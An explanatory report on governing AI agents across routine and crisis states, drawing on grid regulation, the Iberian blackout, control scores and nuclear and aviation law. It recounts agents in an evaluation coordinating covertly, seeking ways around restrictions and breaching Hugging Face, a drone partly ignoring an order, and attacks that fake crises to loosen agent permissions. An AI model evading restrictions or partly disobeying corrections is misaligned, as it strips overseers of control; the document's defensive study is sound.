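# Governing AI Systems in Routine Operation and in Crisis

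## What differs between routine and crisis operation

Runtime governance is the set of rules, permissions, monitoring and human interventions that apply to an AI system while it is operating. It determines, for example, which databases the system may open, which of its actions a person must approve first, and who can switch it off. The system is usually an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by acting through tools or machines, not only by producing text. Programs that read support tickets and issue refunds are agents, as is the software that drives a robotaxi. Rules written for ordinary days can be too slow in an emergency, too loose, or both. Operators can therefore write a separate set of rules for each operating state, a named condition such as routine, alert, crisis or recovery.

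Governance has to happen at runtime because nobody can list an agent's behaviour in advance. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, take the case of an agent with the task of preparing a quarterly report. It may read customer records, query financial databases, fetch competitors' figures from the web and email the result, and on the next run it may take a different route. Reading a database is harmless, and so is sending an email, but reading confidential data and then emailing it to an outsider may be a leak. An instruction in the agent's prompt only makes the leak less likely. Ordinary access control, which grants or denies whole kinds of action, usually ignores what the agent did earlier. Kaptein and colleagues therefore write each rule as a function:

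π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, P the steps it has taken so far, s the action it proposes, and Σ a record of relevant facts about the organisation's agents as a whole. The output is the probability that the action would break the rule. Σ can include a declared crisis, so the same agent, with the same history and proposed action, can get a different probability during an emergency.

Switching rules in this way is much easier if the rules sit outside the agent. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a separate governance layer for robots, with a profile for each setting. The layer may permit a movement in simulation but require approval for it in a room that robots share with people. In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, it intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. It did less well when conditions drifted during an action. Its runtime detection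 rate was 61.3 percent, and robots continued unsafely in 22.2 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent without the layer. Checking a proposed action against a list is evidently easier than noticing a change during a task, which is when a crisis often begins.

### What makes a situation a crisis

An AI system and the people who run it are in a crisis when time is short, the stakes are high and conditions fall outside those in which the system has been tested. This definition adapts one from the study of foreign policy. *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (Hermann, 1969) defines a crisis as a situation that threatens high-priority goals, limits the time to respond and surprises decision-makers. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) keeps the threat and the urgency but replaces surprise with uncertainty, meaning that people must decide without essential information about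 causes and consequences.

For an AI system, surprise and uncertainty both appear as a gap between the present situation and the data and tests used to develop the system. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out that designers typically prepare such systems for variation that can be represented statistically. In a truly new situation, a system may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

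All three features matter, because a situation that lacks one of them calls for a different response. Hermann placed situations inside a cube whose edges measure threat, time and awareness, and he proposed a typical style of decision for each corner. In February 1947 Britain surprised American officials by telling them it would stop its financial aid to Greece. The threat was serious, but the officials had weeks to respond, and their work led to the Marshall Plan. The Berlin blockade of 1948 left much less time but was expected. General Clay had proposed an airlift by early April, and when Soviet forces began to stop traffic on 24 June, he called for one to start the next day. Hermann called such situations reflexive and expected decisions in them to come faster than in a crisis, with room for only minor changes to the plan.

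Hermann's reflexive case explains much about where automation works. When a controller rebalances an electricity grid within milliseconds, the stakes are high and there is almost no time, but its engineers designed and tested it for exactly that event. The controller is therefore in routine operation, even if the city around it is in crisis.

### Crises in the world and crises the AI causes

Most emergencies start outside AI systems, with a storm, an epidemic or a power cut, and AI is one of the tools used in the response. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) surveyed such tools against 45 task areas spanning preparedness, response and recovery. An AI system can also have no role in the response but still need to keep working, as Waymo's robotaxis had to when a blackout hit San Francisco in December 2025.

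Sometimes an AI system itself causes the crisis. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, roughly 700 OpenAI agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation in a controlled environment between 8 and 13 July 2026. They turned an internal software registry into a message board, coordinated with one another and searched for ways around the restrictions that kept them off the internet. They then breached Hugging Face, an AI development platform, and ran code on its production systems. No person had ordered the attack. OpenAI conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have prompted an earlier response, and it later notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agent break-ins could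 open as early as December 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

Emergency planners had begun preparing for such events before this one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control over an AI system as a class of emergency that needs its own protocols. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

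A crisis that comes from outside the AI system calls for different rules than one the system causes. In an outside crisis, operators have a reason to give a sound system more freedom, since it works faster than they do. If the AI is the source, more freedom makes the crisis worse, and the system's own account of events becomes poor evidence. One event can be of both kinds. The July breach was an outside attack for Hugging Face and a failure of its own agents for OpenAI. Operators also cannot always tell in the first hour which kind they face. An agent that starts closing connections during a cyberattack may be shutting the intruder out, or the intruder may have taken it over.

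### Three settings that can change

In a hypothetical company, 200 AI agents administer the computer network. They reset passwords, install updates, open and close connections and look for faults, but they need a person's approval for riskier actions. On an ordinary day they send 40 approval requests an hour to three reviewers, who spend two minutes on each. This takes 80 of the 180 minutes the reviewers have between them each hour, so the queue stays short. When a cyberattack begins, the agents send 300 requests an hour, and the reviewers can clear only 90, even without a break. After the first hour 210 requests are waiting, including some to disconnect machines that the intruder is using to reach others.

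The company can adjust three settings. Autonomy is how much the agents may decide without a person. Oversight tempo is how often and how fast people review, approve or correct what the agents do. Permitted actions are what the agents may do at all in a given operating state, and something outside the AI model has to enforce these limits.

These settings can move in opposite directions during the same hour, so neither "tightening control" nor "loosening control" describes the change well. The company might give agents more autonomy for one task by letting them disconnect an infected laptop without approval, since someone can reconnect it later. It might also shorten the list of permitted actions by forbidding them to create administrator accounts or delete backups, which they could do with approval the day before. A reviewer who used to read the agents' logs once a day might read them every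 ten minutes, so review becomes more frequent even though reviewers approve fewer individual actions.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) similarly distinguishes taking over from checking more closely. In its running example, a coding agent tries to read a file through the wrong path, although an earlier search had located the file, and later reports that a piece of setup is missing when it is in the source code. After the failed read, a supervisor could take control, check the agent's later claims more carefully, or let it continue. Checking is still necessary after a person takes control, because they may continue to work from the agent's suggestions.

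Autonomy is also separate from ability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) grades what an agent can do and what it may do on two different scales. The permission scale has five levels, from A1, where a person calls the agent for each task, to A5, where people only set policies. An organisation can move an agent up or down that scale without reassessing its skills, which is convenient when an emergency begins. However, the skill assessment sets the upper limit on permission, and if it rests on ordinary conditions, nobody knows what that limit is in a crisis.

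*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents earn autonomy through demonstrated reliability, which raises the same difficulty. In the invented company, a year of faultless password resets would be weak evidence of how an agent would behave during an attack. The document's other test, matching the strength of human intervention to the risk and reversibility of each action, applies better in a crisis and is the reason for treating the laptop and the backups differently.

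A written rule can also set the tempo. In *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a bank transfer by an agent starts a clock, and if no manager approves it within 60 seconds, the monitoring system can register a violation and escalate it. The framework also rechecks permissions when an agent's goal shifts, so an agent that moves from analysing data to configuring systems may lose its access to the database. A change of operating state could prompt the same recheck for all 200 agents at once.

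### Dividing decisions between people and AI

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four arrangements for human oversight and match each to a kind of work.

| Arrangement | What people do | Work that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Set safety limits and fallbacks beforehand; take no routine part in operation | Routine operation; stabilising a grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Steady-state operation; predictive maintenance |
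| Human in the loop | Approve each high-impact action before it happens | Restoring and reconfiguring services |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and thresholds for escalation | Unexpected crises; disaster recovery |

When nobody answers, a system with a person on the loop goes ahead, while a system with a person in the loop waits. The company has 210 requests in its queue because of this waiting. Speeding up the reviewers creates another problem, since a person who faces too much context under time pressure may, as Kaptein and colleagues warn, rubber-stamp the request. Some work also has no good moment to ask for approval. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that produce streams of tiny, low-stakes actions whose combined effect can still be severe.

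Human-on-the-loop oversight, in which a person monitors the system and can intervene, also has limits. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that people struggle to oversee agents that act at superhuman speed and scale, and that emergency stops and rollbacks may not help once an agent has done something irreversible.

Under human in command, people decide what matters and set the limits, and the AI works within them. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve this arrangement for the gravest situations. It is the arrangement most easily misread, because it sounds like the tightest control but does not require anyone to approve individual actions. In how it handles single actions, it can resemble A4 on the scale of Zheng and colleagues, where people fix goals and constraints in advance and then stop supervising each step. A crisis can therefore give people more authority over aims and the AI more freedom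 over details. Missile-defence crews face that combination when they decide whether to let a battery fire automatically.

An emergency can need several arrangements at once because it involves different kinds of work. In a large power cut, automatic controls stop the failure from spreading before anyone could react. Drones inspect the lines while an operator watches. Engineers approve each step of reconnecting a district, since an error could cause serious physical harm. Officials decide whether the hospital or the water works gets power first, a choice that involves ethics and law as well as engineering. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore expect systems to switch between arrangements or run several at once, depending on the function.

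The paper bases its scheme on standards, the EU's AI Act and research on crisis management, but does not test it in a control room. It also notes that people under stress make more errors of judgment, pay attention more selectively and tolerate less complexity, so putting a person in charge does not guarantee a good decision.

Organisations that handle dangerous technology already shift authority among people in this way. From the mid-1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant, all of which had excellent safety records. Roberts, a member of the original team, looks back on the research in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Writing about such high-reliability organisations in 1991, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini found that authority shifts between routine, high-tempo and emergency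 work. Routine decisions follow the hierarchy. In high-tempo work and emergencies, decisions move to the people with the relevant expertise, whatever their rank, while managers attend to the larger picture and step in only when something is about to go wrong.

Hermann, by contrast, expected decisions to move up to the highest officials in a crisis. The two accounts are compatible if we distinguish operational decisions from decisions about what to protect, much as Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish approving an action from setting goals.

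The Berkeley findings need some care because, as Roberts acknowledges, most research in the field starts by picking organisations that researchers already think reliable. It therefore cannot easily show that shifting authority caused their good records. The organisations had also taken many years to reach that level. They shifted authority according to expertise, not speed, and that criterion does carry over to AI. By that standard, there is a fair case for letting an agent disconnect an infected laptop if its operators have rehearsed the step with it, but a weak case for letting it decide whether the company should shut down its payment system.

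## Defining the crisis state and detecting its start

An organisation can switch to emergency rules only once it knows an emergency has begun. People can often recognise a crisis, but monitoring software needs quantities to measure and limits to compare them with. A trigger is the measurement or decision that moves a system from one operating state to another. Electricity grid operators use unusually precise triggers, and European law defines many of them numerically.

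### Operating states on the European grid

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) defines five states for a high-voltage grid: normal, alert, emergency, blackout and restoration. Grid operators must determine in real time which state their grid is in. They monitor voltage, power flows, reserves and frequency, which in continental Europe should stay at 50 hertz and falls when people use more power than the plants generate. They also simulate the failure of each item on a list of equipment at least once every 15 minutes, to see whether the grid would survive it. A companion law, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), covers what operators may do in an emergency and afterwards.

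| State | Main criteria in continental Europe | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Voltage and flows within limits; frequency usually within 0.05 Hz of 50 Hz; enough reserves to survive any failure on the list | Operators use ordinary remedies, such as switching equipment or adjusting plants' output |
| Alert | Voltage and flows still within limits, but a listed failure would break them; or reserves down by over 20 percent for more than 30 minutes; or frequency off by over 0.1 Hz for more than 5 minutes, or by over 0.05 Hz for more than 15 | The operator warns all the others if the trouble could spread beyond its area |
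| Emergency | A broken limit; or frequency off by over 0.2 Hz; or an active measure from the operator's defence plan; or critical tools out of service for more than 30 minutes | The operator may dictate plants' output and disconnect users; neighbours must help if they safely can |
| Blackout | Loss of more than half of demand, or no voltage for at least three minutes | The operator may suspend market trading |
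| Restoration | The operator has begun its restoration plan | Operators reconnect the grid in stages; if it has split, one of them manages frequency in each part |

Two of these criteria would be easy to overlook when writing rules for AI agents. One is that a grid enters the alert state when it could not withstand the next failure, even if nothing is wrong yet. The hypothetical company with 200 agents could apply the same test to its three reviewers. They are keeping up with 70 requests an hour, but if one fell ill the other two could clear only 60, so by this test the company is already in the alert state.

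Under the other criterion, the grid is in an emergency if its operator's critical tools fail for more than half an hour, even if power is flowing normally, because the operator may no longer be able to monitor or control the grid. The equivalent for the company would be losing the logs of what its agents are doing.

When grid frequency falls far enough, relays disconnect customers without anyone having to make a decision. They disconnect about 5 percent of national demand at 49 Hz and a total of about 45 percent by 48 Hz, in at least six steps of no more than 10 percent each. The legal target rises linearly between the two points, so it is 25 percent at 48.5 Hz. Operators must avoid adding any deliberate delay to the time the relays and circuit breakers need. This is pre-authorisation, meaning approval given before a crisis for a defined action under defined conditions. People made the difficult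 choices in advance, including which customers get special terms for disconnection.

An operator may suspend the electricity market in a blackout, or in an emergency when it has exhausted the market's options and further trading would make conditions worse. It may also do so if trading would seriously slow restoration or if the necessary communications have failed. Each operator must define these situations using "objectively defined parameters", such as the percentage of demand disconnected, and set a waiting time for each one before suspension can begin. A regulator approves the rules, and the operator publishes them. Within 30 days of trading resuming, the operator must explain in a report why it suspended the market.

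The difference in timing makes sense because a grid that is short of power can collapse in seconds, whereas a market can usually run for a few more minutes without much harm, and stopping it by mistake would disrupt companies in several countries. The delay before each of an AI agent's crisis rules takes effect should likewise depend on how fast the harm grows and how much damage a mistake would do, so a single declaration should not change every rule at once.

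### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first due to excessive voltage. The panel found no single cause. The blackout is a well-documented example of a system passing through its operating states faster than people could follow, although it involved generators, relays and manual switching rather than AI.

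Trouble had begun half an hour earlier, when power and frequency swung back and forth in two separate episodes. Operators damped both, but their actions raised the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that, among other measures, they reconnected ten lines and cut exports to France, which left many lines carrying less power. Voltage tends to rise on lightly loaded lines. The high voltage then caused power plants to disconnect. Each disconnection reduced the flows further and removed a plant that had been helping to hold the voltage down, making the next disconnection more likely.

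*Six months after the Iberian blackout* (Modern Power Systems, 2025) gives the timing from the panel's earlier factual report. At 12:32:00, voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was below 420 kV, within the Spanish limit of 435 kV, and the swings had stopped. Over the next minute, small wind and solar generators began to disconnect. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Plants in Badajoz with about 725 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, followed by another 930 megawatts in the next two seconds. At 12:33:19, the peninsula's grid began to lose synchronization with the rest of Europe. The last link to France disconnected just before 12:33:24, and the system collapsed.

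By the regulation's criteria, the emergency state began no later than 12:33:19, when automatic disconnection of customers started, and perhaps three seconds earlier, when a reading in Badajoz reached 435.4 kV. The blackout came by 12:33:24, so the emergency state lasted roughly five to eight seconds. Even the full 84 seconds from 12:32:00 to the blackout is less than a tenth of the interval between two of the required simulations. In its first account of the investigation, ENTSO-E (2025) reported that the system's variables were within their normal range at the moment of the incident.

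The automatic defences did start, but they responded to low frequency when the initial problem was high voltage. The relays that disconnect customers act when frequency is low, and frequency fell only after high voltage had shut down a large part of generation. Disconnecting customers can also raise voltage further, since much of their equipment helps to lower it. The operators had shunt reactors, large coils that lower voltage, but staff had to switch them by hand. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

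The voltage limits also left little room for a warning. Portugal's upper limit on the 400-kilovolt grid is 420 kV. Spain's is 435 kV, and Bialek notes that plants are supposed to stay connected up to that same level. An operator who waited for the limit would be acting just as plants were allowed to disconnect. For an AI system too, the threshold for a crisis should be far enough from the point of serious harm for the planned response to work, and engineers can only set that distance if they know how long the response takes.

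Requiring a reading to last for a minimum time can also hide a real event. European operators classify incidents afterwards on a scale separate from the five operating states. According to an extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spanish voltage exceeded 110 percent of its nominal value for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the high voltage behind the blackout did not qualify. The earlier swings met none of the scale's criteria either.

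Declaring an emergency faster would have helped little here. The panel instead wants defence plans that can handle rapid voltage changes. *The SO presents its report* (2025), from the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, emphasises a voltage-control service covering every kind of generation. Such controls would run all the time, with no need to declare an emergency first. Protection has to be part of routine operation when harm can arrive within seconds, while a separate crisis state is useful for events that leave at least a few minutes to act differently.

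### Measuring human control

The grid's triggers mostly measure the condition of the grid itself. An AI system can also slip out of its operators' control while everything around it looks normal, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a trigger for this case, designed for military AI agents. The Control Quality Score is a number between 0 and 1 that software recalculates throughout a mission:

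CQS(t) = min(n₁(t), n₂(t), n₃(t), n₄(t), n₅(t), n₆(t))

Each of the six metrics also runs from 0 to 1:

- n₁, interpretive alignment, is how closely the agent's understanding of its instructions matches what the operators meant.
- n₂, correction impact, is the change in behaviour that a correction produces, divided by the change the operator intended, and then measured against a target.
- n₃, epistemic alignment, falls as the agent's confidence in important judgments departs from the operator's. The largest gap counts.
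- n₄ is the unspent part of an irreversibility budget. Every action has a score for how hard it is to undo, and when the total reaches the commander's limit the agent must stop and ask for a new authorisation.
- n₅, freshness, falls with the time since the agent and its operator last confirmed that they had the same picture.
- n₆, swarm coherence, is the share of agents in a group that respond and behave consistently.

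The score equals the lowest metric and determines which rules apply. Software outside the agent enforces the restrictions so that the agent cannot reason its way around them.

| Score | Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission under routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Continue, with more checkpoints, active review and small test corrections |
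| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Take reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Protect themselves; anything else needs a person's approval each time |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Follow a predefined safe behaviour, with no autonomous actions |

Sahoo illustrates the scheme with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. The mission starts with a score of 0.92. After 23 minutes, an adversary feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target nearby, and three drones treat the data as real. Their confidence no longer matches the operator's, so epistemic alignment drops to 0.64 and the score falls with it. The level changes to Elevated, and the commander adds checkpoints and sends the three drones a test correction.

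At minute 28 the commander tells the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the area. The epistemic alignment score is now 0.58, which puts the whole group under Restricted rules. Five minutes later the commander resets the third drone's beliefs about the target, and the software flags the false data source for all eight drones. The score recovers to 0.71. At minute 45 a scheduled checkpoint confirms every drone's condition, and with the score at 0.86 the group returns to Normal. A review after the mission is required because the score fell below 0.6.

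At minute 28 in this example, the six metrics are 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0. Using their average, 0.78, instead of their minimum would have left the drones at Elevated and free to take irreversible actions while one of them was partly ignoring an order.

Sahoo constructed this scenario, choosing both the thresholds and the readings, and acknowledges that the metrics still need calibrating against real data. The scores also depend heavily on the settings. The third drone's correction ratio of 0.4 becomes a metric of 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6, but the readings at the start and at minute 33 imply a target of 1. With a target of 1, the drone would have scored 0.40 at minute 28, on the edge of Minimal, where nearly every action needs a person's approval. The irreversibility budget only runs down unless someone grants more, and it stood at 0.71 at minute 33, so the recovery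 to a score of 0.86 would require an additional grant, which the scenario does not mention.

Some of the metrics would be hard to collect during an emergency, when they matter most. Measuring epistemic alignment requires operators to state how confident they are in each key judgment, and they may not have time. Freshness is much easier to measure, since it needs only a clock. A company could reasonably start with the simpler measurements, such as the time since a person last confirmed what the agents were doing and the share of corrections that had the intended effect.

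A lower control score also always reduces the agents' freedom, but operators facing an outside emergency may want to give them more. The score therefore cannot replace a trigger that detects the emergency itself, such as an attack, a storm or a power cut.

### False alarms and late detection

Suppose the company with 200 agents suffers two real cyberattacks a year and its software checks for one every hour, or 8,760 times a year. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would raise about nine false alarms annually. Even if it caught both attacks, fewer than one in five of its crisis declarations would be real. Attacks are so rare that a low error rate, applied to thousands of quiet hours, produces more false alarms than real ones.

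Requiring two signals to agree, such as unusual network traffic and a burst of failed logins, can greatly reduce false declarations. If each signal has a false-positive rate of 1 percent per hour, ten times the single detector's rate, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in the same hour 0.01 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.01), or about once a year.

Independence between signals is hard to achieve, even when it seems safe to assume. A software update can cause strange traffic and failed logins at the same time, and two detectors that read the same faulty log will make the same mistake. If the second signal misfires in more than a tenth of the hours when the first one does, the company gets more false declarations than it had with the single detector.

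| Trigger | False declarations a year | Share of declarations that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One signal, 0.1 percent false positives | 8.8 | 19 percent |
| Two independent signals, 1 percent each | 0.9 | 70 percent |
| Two signals, 1 percent each; the second joins a fifth of the first's false alarms | 17.5 | 10 percent |
| Two signals, 1 percent each, that always err together | 88 | 2 percent |

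The table assumes that every trigger catches both attacks, which makes the paired signals look better than they are. If each signal independently detects 90 percent of attacks, requiring both detects only 81 percent, so the company would miss about one attack in five instead of one in ten. The Control Quality Score is instead prone to false alarms, because any one of its six metrics can lower the level. If each metric independently gave a false low reading 1 percent of the time, the score would be falsely low almost 6 percent of the time.

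With hourly checks, an attack that starts at a random moment goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. The agents' approval queue grows by 210 requests an hour during an attack, so about 105 would be waiting by the time anyone declared a crisis. Checking every minute would shorten the delay, but at the same error rate per check it would also produce over 500 false alarms a year. Many of those would come in clusters from the same cause, and the company could wait for a signal to persist for several minutes before acting on it. That would bring back some of the delay, and such a filter can also miss real problems, as the 30-second rule on the Iberian grid shows.

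An alert state eases the conflict. The company could go on alert when either signal fires and declare a crisis only when both do. If the signals are independent, it would have around 174 false alerts a year, or roughly one every two days. The response to an alert therefore has to be much less disruptive than stopping all 200 agents, such as calling in a fourth reviewer from other work or reading the agents' logs every ten minutes. The company would still have only about one false crisis a year, and in a real attack its reviewers would often have started responding before both signals fired.

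### Faked crises

These calculations assume that errors are accidental, but an adversary can cause them deliberately. Sahoo uses the term "denial-of-governance" for attacks that lower the control score to tighten an agent's rules. An attacker could inject odd data to make the drones drop to Restricted, or plant evidence that a sound data source is compromised so that a reset erases accurate beliefs. The attacker could also fake erratic behaviour in healthy drones so that the software isolates them. Sahoo suggests randomly varying the thresholds within approved ranges, keeping their exact values secret, and including such attacks in tests.

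An adversary might also fake a crisis to loosen the rules. Suppose the company's crisis rules allow agents to disconnect infected laptops without approval. An intruder could stage a noisy but harmless attack on a branch office, wait for the declaration, and then plant signs of infection on the security team's laptops. The agents, correctly following their rules, would disconnect the people defending the network. The intruder would have much more to gain if the declaration also allowed agents to rewrite firewall settings or create accounts. Whoever is authorized to declare a crisis should know exactly which permissions the declaration grants.

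Faking a signal is much harder when several parties can measure it separately. Grid frequency is nearly the same across a connected area, and anyone there can measure it. Grid operators can publish their rules for suspending the market partly because a false reading would be easy to expose. A log file on one server has no such check, so an intruder who controls the server, or an agent with access to it, can write entries that set off the trigger. The company should therefore take its two signals from systems that do not share a password or an administrator, and the agents should not be able to write to either. An agent's own report of an emergency is a good reason to investigate, but it should not be enough to give that agent more freedom.

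Secret thresholds make accountability harder, because outsiders cannot check a rule they cannot see. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the states and what each one permits, and to show the exact thresholds only to an auditor or regulator.

The company could also require stronger evidence to loosen restrictions on the agents than to tighten them. A low control score or a suspected attack would be enough to restrict the agents, but they would gain freedom only if two separate signals confirmed the attack and the control score was high. During a confirmed attack, agents could disconnect laptops on their own with a score of 0.9 but would still have to ask with a score of 0.58. An intruder could exploit this by pushing the score down, and the company would again rely on three reviewers with a growing queue. The delay would be serious in the middle of an attack, but probably less harmful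 than giving more freedom to agents that the intruder may already control.

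## Deciding who may declare a crisis and change the rules

A trigger can show that an emergency has probably begun, but someone still needs the authority to change the rules. Five parties could have it. The operator runs the AI system and usually notices trouble first. A public authority, such as a fire chief or a judge, can weigh the interests of people outside the company. Lawmakers can decide in advance, as they did for the relays that disconnect customers when grid frequency falls. The AI's supplier can set limits by contract or train them into the model. The AI system itself could also decide.

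Deciding in advance is the fastest and most predictable option, but it works only for events that somebody foresaw. It is harder to decide who may act when the written rules do not fit, a problem nuclear plants and airlines faced long before AI agents existed.

### Nuclear plants and aircraft

Until 1983, federal regulations gave the staff of a US nuclear plant no right to depart from its operating licence, even in an emergency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed an exception in 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island. During that accident, staff needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks that use pressurised nitrogen to push water into the reactor, to keep the nitrogen out of the core. The plant's technical specifications, the detailed limits and procedures in its licence, prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need. The NRC also recognised that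 staff were reluctant to break their licence, so strict compliance could hinder efforts to protect the public.

Section 50.54(x) of the US nuclear regulations (eCFR) lets a plant take reasonable action outside its licence when that action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety. The exception applies only if no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". Staff therefore do not have to prove that no such alternative existed, only that they could not readily see one.

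Under section 50.54(y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action before anyone takes it. The plant must then report it. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets a limit of one hour for departures from the technical specifications, compared with four hours for a shutdown that the specifications require. While the event continues, staff must also report how well their measures are working and any plant behaviour they do not understand.

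A review group that studied Three Mile Island had recommended that the most senior people available from both the plant and the NRC should agree to any departure. The NRC considered this but refused to include its staff, arguing that there would be no time, that responsibility for safety would shift away from the plant, and that the inspectors on site might not be qualified to judge. It chose instead to review each case afterwards and to take enforcement action only if the departure was unreasonable in the circumstances. The proposal gave little guidance on recognising a suitable emergency and no standards for the later review, and the NRC asked for public comments on both.

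One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wanted a senior operator to make the decision because ordinary operators were not trained in the reasons behind the technical specifications. But a later draft, NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), gives the decision to more senior managers if they are available, even if they have no operator's licence and consult no one who does. An earlier industry template was stricter and required the emergency director to get a licensed senior operator's approval. The template is the better model for AI systems because a manager who outranks the engineers may not know why a restriction exists or what could happen without it.

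A plant's staff can declare only the kind of emergency they can judge, such as a danger to their reactor. The same regulations also allow departures from a licence in a national security emergency, but the staff cannot judge whether the country is in danger, and only an act of Congress or a presidential order can establish that kind of emergency.

Pilots have broader authority and less supervision. Under eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a pilot facing an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action may depart from any of the general operating rules, to the extent the emergency requires. The pilot needs no one's approval and must send a written report only if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requests one. Others still need to know what the aircraft is doing, so FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) tells pilots who depart from an air traffic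 clearance to notify controllers as soon as possible and obtain a new one.

This freedom makes sense for someone who has the best view of the problem, may have only seconds to act and will probably share the consequences. Drone pilots are on the ground and do not share them, but eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives the remote pilot in command the same authority. The rule gives it to a person, who can lose a licence over a bad decision, and not to the software that keeps the drone in the air.

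The nuclear rule is a closer fit for the hypothetical company with 200 agents. A mistaken order to the agents can affect every machine on the network within minutes, while the manager who gave it is in no physical danger. If the written crisis rules offer no adequate way to stop an intruder, the company could let the security manager on duty go beyond them. An engineer who understands the restriction would have to approve first, and someone outside the response team would receive a report within an hour. The company would need a qualified person on duty at all times, but it would not have to list every possible attack.

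### Approval after the fact in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses a similar structure for two kinds of AI system, but it lets the authorities begin before they have outside approval. Article 46 concerns high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for critical infrastructure and some police work. The law firm page Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure* reproduces the provision, which works as follows:

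1. In ordinary times, a high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before anyone sells it or puts it into service.
2. For exceptional reasons, a national market surveillance authority can authorise the use of a specific system while the assessment is still under way. The reasons must concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation is temporary and applies only in that country.
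3. If even this would take too long, law-enforcement or civil protection authorities may start using the system at once. They need exceptional reasons of public security or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay.
4. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results and outputs.
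5. If it agrees, it informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. After an objection the Commission decides whether the authorisation was justified, and the national authority must withdraw it if it was not.

In an emergency, the authority may approve a system before its assessment is finished, but only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's technical requirements. This principle is sensible but hard to apply, because the assessment is the usual way to find out whether a system meets them.

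Refusing approval afterwards is also a weak safeguard against irreversible actions. Suppose a civil protection agency uses an unassessed model to predict which streets will flood, evacuates them, and learns the next day that the authority has refused approval. The agency can delete the forecast, but it has already moved the residents and may have left others in greater danger. Approval afterwards works better when people can still change the decisions that begin with the AI's outputs.

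Private companies cannot use the urgent route. An electricity company that wanted to use an unassessed system during a storm would have to wait for authorisation, even if its engineers understood the danger better than the civil protection agency.

Article 5 is stricter. It covers police use of real-time remote biometric identification, such as matching live camera images of a crowd against photographs of suspects. The Act prohibits this except for a few purposes, including searching for abducted people and preventing terrorist attacks. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In justified urgent cases, police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours.

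The European Commission's *Recital 35*, which explains the provision's purpose, describes urgency as a situation in which it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get authorisation first. Police must then limit their use of the system to the absolute minimum necessary and explain why they could not ask earlier. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data, including the images collected and any matches. Officials also may not base a decision that harms someone legally on a match alone.

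The 24-hour limit is an important difference, because "without undue delay" in Article 46 leaves room for argument about when a request is late. The duty to explain the delay also discourages police from treating urgency as routine, since an independent reviewer would see the same excuse repeatedly.

| Rule | Purpose | Necessity | Approver | Report or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Protect public health and safety | Immediate need, and no adequate action within the licence is apparent | A licensed senior operator or a superior, before the action | Plant notifies the NRC within one hour |
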